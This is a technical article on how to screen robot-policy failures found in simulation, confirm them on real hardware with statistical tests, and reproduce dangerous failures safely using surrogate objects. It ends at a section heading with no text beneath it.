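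A narrow failure that depends on one quantity deserves attention even if it is hard to stage, while one that depends on three is negligible by itself unless a single occurrence would be dangerous. But 500 separate failures of the rarest kind would together lead to the loss of a mug a day, and a team can't tell from finding one of them how many others exist. To estimate their combined effect, the team can take ordinary simulated scenes, shift the objects at random by as much as they vary in deployment, and compare the failure rate with that of unshifted repeats.

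## Which simulated failures deserve a hardware trial?

A failure deserves a hardware trial if it passes several quick checks in simulation and would matter when the robot is in use. A few rejected failures, picked at random, deserve one too. Teams need a rule because a search can return hundreds of failures overnight, while hardware trials are slow. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for half a day to set up the scenario for their track tests, and another half day for around 25 runs.

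### Six checks before the robot moves

Screening starts with an exact replay, like SimuGuard's, to check that the same motor commands lead to the same outcome. Some common simulators fail this test. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that repeated tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, varied significantly despite identical starting conditions and events. For a small wheeled robot, Valle and colleagues list possible causes of such variation, including floating-point arithmetic, event scheduling, image processing and communication delays. Recording the motor commands may not be enough. Zhou and colleagues found that some benchmark code changes the scene between physics steps, for example by setting a door's position, so a replay has to reproduce those changes too.

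A replay repeats the policy's old actions, so the team also needs fresh rollouts to see how often the policy fails. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of its simulated tests gave inconsistent results, and discarded them. Discarding them makes sense for a clean dataset, but a policy can also fail unpredictably on a real robot. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* counts a failure as valid only if it recurs in all five reruns in another simulator. A failure that happens in 80% of runs would pass that test only 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so it is better to record the failure rate than to require a failure in every rerun.

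The next check changes numerical settings with no real-world counterpart, such as the time step. If the step shrinks from 4 to 2 milliseconds and the policy still acts at the same rate, a real weakness should remain about as common. A smaller step doesn't expose every error, though. PhysX tries to remove a false overlap within one step, so halving the step should roughly double the speed at which a can flies out of RoboTwin's basket. Limiting how fast overlapping objects separate does expose that error. Changing these settings can also alter outcomes that no artifact caused, so the team should make the change just before the suspicious contact, as SimuGuard does, or compare failure rates over many new rollouts.

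Then the team runs the scenario in a second physics engine. Switching simulators doesn't always change the engine, because RoboTwin, NVIDIA's Isaac Lab and the ManiSkill benchmark all use PhysX, while LIBERO and RoboCasa both use MuJoCo. The engine's settings can also change the result. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, a third engine, Bullet, pushed a can out of a 20-millimeter overlap at about 1 meter per second with its default settings, almost the same speed as MuJoCo. With stronger error correction, Bullet pushed it out at 10 meters per second.

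Two engines can still share a wrong mass or friction value, so the fourth check varies such quantities at random. For a cup, the team might vary the mass by 10%, the friction coefficient from 0.3 to 0.6, the control delay from 20 to 60 milliseconds and the camera position by 5 millimeters. The ranges should cover the team's uncertainty about its real setup. Fremont and colleagues suggest that tests with less variation between simulated runs are more likely to reproduce on the track. A failure that becomes rare under variation may still be real but happen only in a narrow range of conditions, so the team should lower its priority rather than discard it.

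A person or a vision-language model then reviews the episode for physically impossible events, ideally with object speeds and contact depths next to the video. On RoboLab, for example, Zhou and colleagues saw objects stick to an open gripper or pass through it. The reviewer also has to judge whether the event caused the failure, because some of these events have little effect. In LIBERO, 650 of 2,000 stored starting scenes place objects partly inside the table or floor, but the objects come to rest before the policy acts, and its success rate barely changes. Automatic flags can shorten the review. On RoboDojo, keeping only the flags for deep overlaps raised the share of flags that marked real artifacts from 30% to 65%, but discarded 29% of the real artifacts.

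The last check groups the surviving failures into modes so that the team can test one representative of each. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026), a study of driving software, describes each failure by numbers such as the smallest distance to another road user, the car's speed and its hardest braking. It then groups the failures with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters and leaves isolated points ungrouped. For a robot arm, the numbers could include the stage of the task, the gripper's distance from the object as it closes and the object's final position. Isolated failures need individual review, since each may be the only example of its mode.

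*Simulator Ensembles* sorts test roads into a grid by number of turns and sharpest curve, then rechecks three random failures from each cell that contains any. Rechecking five made no significant difference. But such a grid groups failures by scenario rather than cause, and on the test track a single scenario failed for several different reasons. A large group may therefore need two or three representatives. These should be typical failures, because the most extreme failure in a group is the most likely to contain a large simulator error.

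### How much does a screen improve the odds?

Suppose that 30% of the candidates are genuine, meaning that they would recur on hardware. Genuine failures pass the screen 80% of the time, and artifacts pass 20% of the time. Out of 100 candidates:

| | Candidates | Pass | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Artifacts | 70 | 14 | 56 |
| Total | 100 | 38 | 62 |

By Bayes' rule,

share of passing candidates that are genuine = (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 ÷ 0.38 = 63%

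The screen cuts the number of failures to test from 100 to 38 and doubles the share that are genuine. It also discards 6 of the 30 genuine failures.

The result depends heavily on the share of candidates that are genuine before screening. If that share is only 5%, as could happen with a badly reconstructed scene, the same screen raises it to just 17%. Repairing the simulator would then be more useful than screening its output.

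### Two simulators with the same mistake

A second check with the same pass rates would raise the share of genuine failures from 63% to 87%, but only if its errors are independent of the first check's. Two simulators often use the same object meshes, guessed friction values and simplified contact shapes, so an artifact that appears in one is more likely to appear in the other. In the next table, the second check always passes 80% of the remaining genuine failures, or about 19, and only the number of the 14 remaining artifacts that it passes varies.

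| Remaining artifacts that pass the second check | Artifacts left | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent errors) | 2.8 | 87% |
| 50% | 7 | 73% |
| 80% | 11.2 | 63% |
| 100% | 14 | 58% |

At 80%, the second check achieves nothing except the loss of another five genuine failures. Above 80%, it makes the list worse.

The share of failures that recur in another simulator can vary widely with the policy and the simulators used. *Simulator Ensembles* searched for roads on which lane-keeping software fails in two simulators at once, then rechecked the failures in a third. When the search used BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of one neural network's failures recurred in Udacity, but only 25% of another's did. When the search used BeamNG and Udacity, 80% of that second network's failures recurred in Donkey. A team therefore can't assume that rates measured on one policy will hold for the next. Even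 the 99% rate is not proof of a real weakness, because Donkey and Udacity both run on the Unity game engine and the study confirmed its failures only in simulators.

Overall agreement between simulators is a poor guide too. Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both a fast, simplified driving simulator and a slow, detailed one. The two agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another, but in nearly all of those, neither reported a failure. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios.

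According to the paper's footnote, only 6.5% and 9.3% of the two systems' failures in the fast simulator recurred in the detailed one. The main text contradicts the footnote about which simulator reported more failures, and if the text is right, the shares are 11% and 25%, which is still low. Under either reading, the published rates imply that for one system, scenarios that failed in the fast simulator were less than half as likely as an average scenario to fail in the detailed one. Two detailed physics engines should agree more often, since the fast simulators skip realistic sensing and much of the vehicle's physics. But a team should measure agreement on failures separately, because a long list of easy scenarios can make almost any pair of simulators look consistent.

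### Learning where the simulator is wrong

A team can replace fixed checks with a model, trained on a few hardware trials, that predicts which simulated results carry over. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) explain an early version, the transferability approach, in *Crossing the Reality Gap*. They wanted a small four-legged robot to walk as far as possible in ten seconds. The best gaits found in simulation covered an average of 1,294 millimeters there but only 411 on the real robot.

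Only two numbers controlled the gait, so the researchers could map the whole range with 5,500 trials each on the robot and in simulation. The simulated map had four peaks, but the real one had only one important peak. In one zone, both maps showed good gaits, and the simulated movements looked like the real ones. The task was therefore to learn where the simulator was accurate.

Their method does this with about ten robot trials. Every 20 rounds of the search, the robot tries the candidate that differs most from the others, and the researchers measure how far its real path departs from the simulated one. For an untested gait, the prediction is a weighted average:

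predicted mismatch = Σ wᵢmᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

Here mᵢ is the mismatch measured in trial i, and the weight wᵢ shrinks as the simulated behavior in trial i becomes less similar to the new gait's. The search then looks for gaits that walk far in simulation and have a small predicted mismatch.

Mouret and colleagues argue that mismatch is easier to learn than performance. Predicting how far a gait will carry the robot requires something close to a new simulator, while a simple rule, such as distrusting very fast leg movements, may be enough to predict a mismatch. In their experiments, the method produced gaits that carried the real robot farther than those from any alternative, including optimizing directly on the robot. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) reports that one such gait covered 1.19 meters in simulation and 1.09 in reality. It also mentions uses in humanoid walking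 and in helping a damaged six-legged robot recover.

SimFusion applies a similar idea to failure search, with the detailed simulator in place of the robot. A classifier learns to predict from a scenario's parameters whether the fast and detailed simulators will agree. If its score for agreement is above 0.8, only the fast simulator runs. In equal time, this method found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as searching in the detailed simulator alone.

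Sorokin and colleagues credit the classifier for this gain, but their control experiment suggests that it contributed only part. Choosing a simulator with the classifier found only 17% and 22% more failures in the two driving systems than choosing one at random. For the second system, a lane-change planner, that implies about 36 failures per search with random choice, compared with 44 with the classifier and 16 with the detailed simulator alone, so most of the improvement there came from mixing in fast runs.

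No one appears to have published such a predictor trained on hardware trials of manipulation failures found by search. A team could start building one by recording a few features of every failure it tests, such as the deepest contact overlap, the failure rate under random variation and the result in the second engine. With 20 or 30 tested failures, it could fit only a very simple rule.

### Genuine failures that the screen throws away

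A serious objection to screening failures with a second simulator is that it can reject genuine ones. Simulators agree most about things they model well, such as rigid boxes on flat tables, and no common engine accurately simulates a crumpled bag or a wet glass. If the first simulator happens to predict correctly that the real robot will drop the bag, a second simulator that is wrong in a different way may well show success, and the screen then rejects a genuine failure. Because the team tests only the failures that passed, it sees a good reproduction rate and concludes that the screen works, without finding out which rejected failures were genuine.

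The transferability approach makes the problem worse if a team applies it unchanged to failures. A search for a good gait can avoid badly simulated movements with little loss, because one good gait is enough, but a robot that will have to pick up bags can't avoid bags even if its simulator models them badly.

Screening does lose some genuine failures, but a team can estimate the loss by testing a random sample of the rejected candidates on hardware. Suppose a search returns 200 candidates, each from a different group. The screen passes 76 and rejects 124. Hardware tests confirm 48 of the 76. The team also tests 20 of the 124 rejected candidates, chosen at random, and two of those failures recur.

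estimated genuine failures lost = 124 × 2 ÷ 20 ≈ 12

estimated share of genuine failures that pass = 48 ÷ (48 + 12) = 80%

The audit increases the hardware work by about a quarter and gives only a rough estimate. Two of the 20 failures recurred, so the 95% interval is 3% to 30%, or about 3 to 37 genuine failures lost by the screen. The share of genuine failures that pass the screen could therefore be as low as 56% or as high as 93%. Even if none of the 20 had recurred, the screen could have lost up to 20 genuine failures.

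The causes of the two recurrences may be more useful than the estimate. If both involve soft packaging, the team can stop using the second engine to reject scenes with soft objects. It should also record which check rejected each candidate, because a check that rejects many genuine failures needs to change even if the screen does well overall.

Sorokin and colleagues did a similar audit between their two simulators. They sampled scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator and had never run in the detailed one, then ran the sample in the detailed simulator. There, 20% of the sample failed in the pedestrian-braking scenario and 16% in the lane-change scenario. If nearly all the fast runs had passed, the searches missed roughly 200 failures and found 1,481 in the braking scenario, and missed about 60 and found 263 in the lane-change one. They would therefore have missed between a tenth and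 a fifth of the failures they could have found. The paper does not give the sample sizes.

### Severity, recurrence or information?

Even after screening, the list may be too long for the available robot time. A team can rank it by how much harm a failure would do, by how likely it is to recur on hardware, or by how much the trial would teach about the simulator. For a trial with a probability p of confirming the failure, a standard measure of the information gained, in bits, is

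−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is largest at p = 0.5, where the outcome is hardest to predict. Here are three invented candidates. The harm column gives the expected yearly harm if the failure is genuine, in arbitrary units.

| Candidate | Chance of recurring | Yearly harm | Chance × harm | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug slips from the gripper | 90% | 1 | 0.9 | 0.47 bits |
| Arm tips a kettle toward a person | 20% | 100 | 20 | 0.72 bits |
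| Cup catches on the rim of a basket | 50% | 2 | 1 | 1.00 bits |

Each column alone gives a bad ranking in some cases. Testing the failures most likely to recur first, such as the mug, produces a high reproduction rate but mostly confirms what the simulator already models well. Ranking by harm alone would favor simulator errors that look very dangerous, such as an object flying across the room at 20 meters per second. Multiplying harm by the chance of recurring corrects for this.

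The harm estimate also has to include how often the situation occurs. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the bugs each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. They warn that a search for difficult scenarios may find many such bugs, and that fixing them may improve safety less than fixing a few common ones.

A hardware trial is worth running only if its result would change another decision. The basket trial is a poor use of the robot if it settles only one minor failure. But if 40 other candidates depend on the same kind of contact with a thin wall, the result affects how the team should treat all of them, and it may be worth running the basket trial before the mug trial.

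A team with time to test 30 candidates might test the 20 with the highest probability multiplied by harm, five whose results would bear on many other candidates, and five picked at random from those the screen rejected. The team has to pick the last five without ranking them, because a sample of the most promising rejects would overestimate how many real failures the screen had missed.

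## How many physical trials confirm or refute a failure?

If a scenario makes the policy fail most attempts at a task it normally does well, ten trials in that scenario and ten in an ordinary one are usually enough to confirm the failure. If the scenario only raises the failure rate from 10% to 20%, confirming the increase takes about 200 trials in each. A single failed trial is weak evidence, because it rules out only failure probabilities below 5% at 95% confidence.

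### Waiting for the first failure

Let q be the probability that the robot fails in one trial of a scenario. If the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. To see at least one failure with 95% confidence, a team needs

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ 0.95, or n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − q)

For q = 0.1, this is −3.00 ÷ −0.105 = 28.4, so the team needs 29 trials.

The same equation gives the highest failure probability that remains plausible after n trials without a failure. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

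upper bound on q ≈ 3 ÷ n

Thirty successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%, and 300 with a rate of up to about 1%. For short runs, the rule slightly overestimates the upper bound, giving 30% after ten successes when the exact bound is 26%.

The number of successful trials needed to refute a predicted failure depends on the predicted failure rate. Five successes in a row are enough to refute a rate of 50%, because they would happen only 3% of the time if that rate were correct. Refuting a rate of 10% takes 29 successes in a row. These counts assume that the object's placement varies from trial to trial.

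If the policy also fails in 10% of ordinary trials, 29 trials of almost any scene will probably include a failure. The team therefore has to compare the candidate with the nominal scenario, which is the same task without the change the search made.

This comparison needs new nominal trials, because conditions in the lab may have changed since an old baseline was measured. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto et al., 2024) describes a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four starting positions. After someone reorganized the lab, it failed in all eight trials from the same positions. If those eight trials had been testing a failure found by search, comparing them with the old baseline would have seemed to confirm the failure, since chance alone would produce such a split only 0.2% of the time. New nominal trials would have failed too, showing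 that the failures were not specific to the condition being tested.

The number of trials needed in each scenario depends on both failure rates, a for the nominal scenario and b for the candidate:

n ≈ 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (b − a)²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 60% and 70%, the formula gives 354 trials, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives 356 using a slightly different version of it. This table assumes the policy fails in 10% of nominal trials.

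| Real failure rate of the candidate | Trials to see one failure | Trials in each scenario to confirm a rise from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | no rise to confirm |
| 20% | 14 | 197 |
| 30% | 9 | 59 |
| 50% | 5 | 17 |

For small samples the formula is a little optimistic, and an exact test needs a few more trials than the last row suggests.

### Nine successes in 40 against 36 in 40

Suppose a robot succeeds in 9 of 40 candidate trials and 36 of 40 nominal ones, which are the rates that Goel and colleagues reported for their first bent plug. Fisher's exact test starts from the assumption that the scenario makes no difference. The 45 successes would then be spread at random over the 80 trials, and the chance that nine or fewer land among the candidate's 40 is

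p = Σ C(40, k) × C(40, 45 − k) ÷ C(80, 45), summed over k = 5 to 9

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. The result is about 1 in 2 billion.

The size of the drop needs an interval. Wilson's method, which *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) applies to its own robot trials, gives one for each success rate p̂:

center = (p̂ + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

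half-width = z ÷ (1 + z²/n) × √[p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²]

With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the nominal success rate lies between 77% and 96% and the candidate's between 12% and 38%. Newcombe's method combines the two intervals. The measured drop is 67.5 points, and its lower limit is

67.5 − √[(90 − 77)² + (37.5 − 22.5)²] ≈ 48 points

The upper limit, from the other two ends, is 79 points. Even the cautious end of this range is a large effect.

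Five trials of each scenario would have been far less informative. The most likely results are four failures in the candidate scenario and one or none in the nominal scenario. Four failures against one gives p = 0.10, which is inconclusive. To get below 0.05, the candidate has to fail at least four more times than the nominal scenario, such as five against one. With true failure rates of 77.5% for the candidate and 10% for the nominal scenario, that happens only half the time. If the candidate's true rate is 50%, it happens 12% of the time.

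Ten successes in ten trials are equally weak evidence, because the candidate's failure rate could still be 43 points higher than the nominal rate. Even with 4 failures in 40 trials of each scenario, it could be 14 points higher. A test that finds no significant difference therefore refutes the failure only if the interval also excludes any increase that would matter.

Papers on robot hands typically report 10 to 20 real trials per condition without confidence intervals, according to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026). *RoboLab* estimates that after ten trials, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points in either direction. It recommends at least 100 episodes per task for conclusions about a single task, which is easy in a simulator but a lot of work on a physical robot.

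### Stopping early

Fixing the number of trials in advance wastes robot time when the answer is obvious after ten. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) used a fixed number in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, where they tested a policy that pours ice from a red cup into a sink. It succeeded in 4 of 50 trials with another red object on the table and in 38 of 50 with objects of other colors. Their method gives lower bounds of 3.5% and 64% on the two success rates at 95% confidence. It adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes, which smooths out the jumps between whole numbers and makes the bound slightly tighter than the Clopper-Pearson bound. The Clopper-Pearson method can also bound the failure rate from below, and 46 failures in 50 trials put that rate above 82% at the same confidence.

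Such bounds are valid only if the team doesn't stop running trials because it likes the results so far. If it runs an ordinary 5% test after each tenth of the planned data and stops at the first significant result, its chance of a false positive rises to about 19%.

A sequential test accounts for checking the results repeatedly as trials come in. Abraham Wald's classic version compares two specific hypotheses, such as a failure rate of 50% and the ordinary rate of 10%. Each failure is 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 times as likely under the first hypothesis, and each success is 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 0.56 times as likely. The team multiplies these factors after each trial, confirming the failure if the product reaches 19 and rejecting it if the product falls to 1/19. These thresholds keep both error rates near 5%. The test can end after opening with two failures, which give a product of 25, or six successes, which give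 0.03.

In practice, nobody knows either rate exactly. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called STEP that needs only a maximum number of trials and an acceptable false-positive rate. Before the first trial, a program calculates whether the team should stop or continue at each possible pair of success counts. It spreads the allowed false-positive risk evenly over the trials, so with a 5% limit and at most 50 trials of each kind, each new pair of trials can add 0.1 percentage points. If the team reaches the maximum without hitting a stopping point, the result is undecided.

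One of their hardware examples is close to a test of a suspected failure, because it compares the same policy in two kinds of scene. A two-armed robot cleaned up a spill with either a white towel and a short blue mug, as in training, or a checkered towel and a tall cyan mug. It succeeded in 80% of 50 trials with the familiar objects and 28% of 50 with the others. With a maximum of 50 trials per kind of scene, STEP would have stopped after 8 of each, 84 fewer in total than the 100 that were run. With a maximum of 500, it would have stopped after 13 of each. These stopping points depend on the order in which the successes and failures occurred.

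Small differences still take many trials to confirm. Another policy put a carrot on a plate in 68% of trials when other objects were rarely present and 59% when they were more common. After 100 trials of each kind, none of the sequential tests was conclusive. Snyder and colleagues estimate that a confident answer would require allowing up to about 500.

A graded score, such as one that gives credit for a grasp even if the robot later drops the object, can reduce the number of trials further. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to such scores, and *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* puts the reduction at up to 70% compared with a fixed number of trials. But a lower average score shows only that the robot gets less far, so the team still has to record whether it fails in the predicted way.

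### Fifty candidates and some bad luck

A search's worst scores are partly bad luck, which affects how many trials to plan. Suppose failure probabilities in simulation average 10% and vary between scenarios as a Beta(1, 9) distribution, which is equivalent to having already seen one failure in ten rollouts of each. If a scenario then fails in 9 of 10 new rollouts, its expected failure probability is

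(1 + 9) ÷ (10 + 10) = 50%

Errors in the simulator can lower the real failure rate further. A team that plans for a rate of 90% would run too few trials. Five trials of each scenario would confirm a failure about 74% of the time if its real rate is 90%, but about 12% of the time if it is 50%.

Hardware results have the same problem when a team tests many candidates. Suppose 50 candidates are all false alarms, so the robot fails in each at its ordinary rate of 10%. With five trials per candidate, the robot will fail at least once in about 20 candidates and at least twice in about four. There is also a 35% chance that it fails three or more times in at least one candidate, which would then look like a real discovery.

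The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error by the number of tests. With 50 candidates, each needs p below 0.05 ÷ 50 = 0.001. Holm's method is never stricter than Bonferroni and often confirms more failures. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 ÷ 50, the second with 0.05 ÷ 49 and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. In this example, each candidate gets ten trials, and all candidates share a nominal scenario in which the policy failed 4 of 40 trials. The table lists the four worst candidates.

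| Failures in ten trials | p-value | Holm's limit | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.000003 | 0.00100 | yes |
| 7 | 0.0003 | 0.00102 | yes |
| 6 | 0.0020 | 0.00104 | no |
| 4 | 0.041 | not reached | no |

Without a correction, all four would count as confirmed. Holm's method keeps the chance of even one false confirmation below 5%, which may be stricter than necessary for a list of bugs to fix. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false entries on the list. Its threshold for the third-smallest p-value is 3 × 0.05 ÷ 50 = 0.003, so it would also confirm the candidate with six failures.

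Neither correction repairs the estimated failure rates, so the worst candidates still need new trials for a fair estimate.

### Setting up and judging the trials

Before the first trial, the team writes down what counts as a failure, who will judge it, which object positions to use and when to stop. The failure criterion has to be detailed because observers can disagree about the same trial. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit et al.) describes a robot that poured ice into a sink, hesitated and tipped the cup over on the table. Of three authors who watched, two called it a failure and one a success. The paper recommends that the person who designed the behavior write the criterion and somebody else apply it, since a second person is more likely to notice gaps. For a failure found in simulation, the team should also write down the predicted failure mode.

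Nominal and candidate trials should be mixed in random order within one session. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a study with about 2,700 real rollouts, groups trials into bundles. In each bundle, every policy attempts the task once from the same starting scene, in random order, before the operator sets up the next scene. According to *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), which uses the same design, mixing the trials spreads changes in lighting, wear and the operator's attention about equally across the policies. To confirm failures, a bundle could instead contain one nominal trial and one trial of each candidate, all with the same policy.

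Blinding is harder here than in a comparison of policies, because the operator can see that the mug is turned around, whereas which policy is running can be hidden. One solution is to have a second person judge the videos without knowing which scenes the search selected or what it predicted. Adding a few altered scenes that the policy handled well in simulation makes it harder to guess which ones are expected to fail. Judges also make ordinary mistakes. When other people rechecked about 27% of the rollouts in the large study, they disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of cases. That hardly affects a comparison of 10% with 78%, but it could triple an apparent failure rate of 1%.

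To reset the scene, the operator can match the objects to an overlay on the live camera view, as Hickok did. The team should sample the target positions in advance, with about as much variation as it expects in use, then measure and record where each object ended up. It should also log any other departure from the plan, such as a restarted controller or a bumped camera. The team needs a written rule for discarding trials, because an operator who decides to discard a trial only after seeing it fail can erase the failure effect the trials are meant to measure.

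The policy's weights, the control software, the cameras and the gripper pads must stay the same throughout. If one of them changes, the team has to start a new comparison with new nominal trials.

Repeated trials from the same position provide less information than their number suggests. In the shirt experiment before the reorganization, two policies each made five attempts from each of five starting scenes. Both always succeeded in three of the scenes and mostly failed in a fourth. If m trials share a position and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, then n trials are worth only

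effective n = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0.5, 40 trials from eight positions, five at each, give about as much information as 13 independent trials (40 ÷ 3). Spreading the 40 trials over 20 positions, two at each, raises that to about 27.

The same applies to trials that each start from the state the previous one left. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), an industrial benchmark that runs jobs without resetting the scene, recommends treating each whole run as one observation or modeling the dependence. For claims about unfamiliar objects, the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) says the number of objects matters, not the number of rollouts. Forty trials with one glazed mug can confirm a problem with that mug, but not with glazed mugs in general.

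### Dividing 200 trials

Suppose a team has time for 200 trials and has many candidates that all vary the same task. It runs 40 trials on the shared nominal scenario, where the robot fails four times, and divides the other 160 equally among the candidates it tests. Half of the candidates are genuine failures, and in the rest the robot fails at the nominal rate of 10%. The team applies Fisher's test with the Bonferroni correction. The last two columns show how many genuine failures it can expect to confirm if the robot fails in 60% or 40% of their trials.

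| Candidates × trials | Failures needed | Confirmed, 60% rate | Confirmed, 40% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 16 × 10 | 6 of 10 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| 8 × 20 | 9 of 20 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| 4 × 40 | 14 of 40 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

With five trials each, the team tests 16 genuine failures but can confirm hardly any of them. With 40 trials each, it is almost certain to confirm a genuine failure at the 60% rate, but it tests only two. Ten trials each work best at the 60% rate, and 20 or 40 work best at the 40% rate.

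Testing in two stages does better than any of these at the 60% rate. The team first tries 24 candidates three times each and keeps those that fail at least twice. About eight will remain, nearly all of them genuine. The team then runs the other 88 trials on these, 11 each, which confirms 5.9 genuine failures on average. The final test must use only the new trials, because the first three helped select the candidates. Because it does, the correction has to cover only the eight remaining candidates instead of all 24.

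A program can also choose what to test next after each trial. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) does this to rank policies. It divides the allowed error among all pairs of policies, and when it settles one comparison, it reassigns that pair's share to the undecided ones. On one set of real-robot results, it needed about half as many trials as a sequential test with the Bonferroni correction. The method could probably be adapted to compare scenarios instead of policies.

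Badithela and colleagues also let simulated results guide the initial division of the error, which the team must choose before the first hardware trial. A bad simulator can then waste trials but can't invalidate the result. The benefit may be small, though. In a towel-folding test, a video model's predictions correlated at 0.89 with real results but reduced the number of trials only from 204 to 195. To estimate a policy's average success rate, a team can instead pair real trials with simulated ones, which reduced hardware trials by 20% to 25% in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025).

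The best division also depends on what the team will do with the results. If it plans to collect training data for every weakness it finds, three trials each may be enough, since a false alarm only leads to some unnecessary demonstrations. If one dangerous failure would delay a release, that candidate warrants 40 trials by itself. Either way, the 160 candidate trials are what Zhao and colleagues call debug testing, which looks for defects regardless of how often each situation occurs, so they can't measure how often the robot will fail in normal use.

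## How can a dangerous failure be reproduced safely?

A team can reproduce most dangerous failures safely by replacing whatever would do the harm, such as a knife's edge, and keeping whatever the policy reacts to. The failures most worth confirming involve blades, heat, falls, people or liquids near electronics, and a team can't run 40 trials in which a robot hits someone's hand. The harmless replacement object is called a surrogate. It can change how the policy behaves, so the team has to test it before relying on it.

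Published tests of this kind are rare. *MANIGUARD* lists six other safety benchmarks for manipulation, four of which include no tests on a real robot. Google DeepMind repeated the hand and laptop cases from *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* with physical props. The paper cautions that such props are "not fully representative", and it reports no check that the policy responds to them as it would to the real things.

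### Keeping the mistake and replacing the harm

In most of these failures, the policy makes its mistake before any harm occurs. A robot that tips a cup of coffee over a laptop has already failed when the cup tilts, so cold water and a broken laptop are enough to reveal the problem. Each kind of protection keeps some parts of the scene and changes others:

| Protection | What it preserves | What it changes |
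|---|---|---|
| Real knife with the edge ground off | shape, shine, handle, nearly all the weight | it no longer cuts, though the point can still stab |
| Foam or rubber replica | outline and rough color | weight, stiffness, friction, reflections |
| Dummy hand or soft pedestrian target | size, position and outline | natural movement, including pulling away |
| Force sensor in place of a body part | stiffness of that body part | appearance |
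| Water instead of a chemical or hot drink | approximate weight and sloshing | steam, fumes, color, sometimes thickness |
| Break-away fixture | starting position and appearance | the object comes loose above a chosen force |
| Speed and force limits | all the objects | timing and strength of contact |
| Tether | free movement until the line tightens | everything after that, and the line may be visible |
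| Stop just before contact | the real object and most of the approach | the contact and any late correction |

The best way to make the test safe depends on the predicted failure. If the robot is expected to reach for the wrong object, stopping it early loses little information. If the knife is expected to slip out of the gripper, the team needs the real handle and weight, so a blunted knife is much better than a foam one.

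Limiting the speed can hide a failure. If the arm takes twice as long to follow the same path, its accelerations fall to a quarter, and a cup that spills at normal speed may stay full. A person's hand moving through the workspace would also meet the arm at a different point on its path.

Stopping just before contact requires a margin, because the arm keeps moving while the controller reacts and brakes:

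stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

At 0.5 meters per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 5 meters per second squared, the arm travels another 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 centimeters after crossing the stop line. The test can't show whether the policy would have swerved within that distance. Trials with a soft surrogate and no early stop give an estimate of how often it would have. If the arm touches the surrogate in 16 of the 20 trials in which it crosses the stop line, about 80% of the stopped approaches to the real object would probably also have ended in contact.

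### How a surrogate can spoil the test

A policy may not recognize a foam knife as a knife. It might then handle the replica less carefully than a real blade, which creates a false failure, or avoid it as a strange object, which hides a real one. Small visual differences can be enough to change a policy's behavior. In *MANIGUARD*'s simulated tests of a fine-tuned π0.5, changing only the target object's color was one of the two changes that most reduced safe task completion. In the Veo study, all the tested policies had low success rates with unfamiliar objects.

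In the driving study, Fremont and colleagues used a jointed soft dummy meant to look like a pedestrian to the car's sensors. The software lost track of the dummy before the only collision. It might have lost track of a person too, but the paper has no comparison with one, so it is hard to rule out the dummy as a cause of the failure.

Physical differences matter once the robot touches the object. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, two fingers must each press with 1.8 newtons to hold a 150-gram steel knife, but only 0.18 newtons to hold a 15-gram foam copy. A grip of 1 newton would drop the real knife but hold the copy. Lead weights, as in the *AdvGrasp* tests, can make a rubber knife as heavy as the real one, but the balance point has to match too.

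A policy can also look safe in a test with a surrogate because the robot never reaches the surrogate. In *MANIGUARD*'s simulation, policies without extra training broke no safety rule in 78% to 83% of rollouts, but in half to four-fifths of those rollouts the robot never touched any of the task's objects. A team should therefore report how often the robot reached the surrogate along with how often it behaved dangerously.

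### Does the policy approach the surrogate like the real thing?

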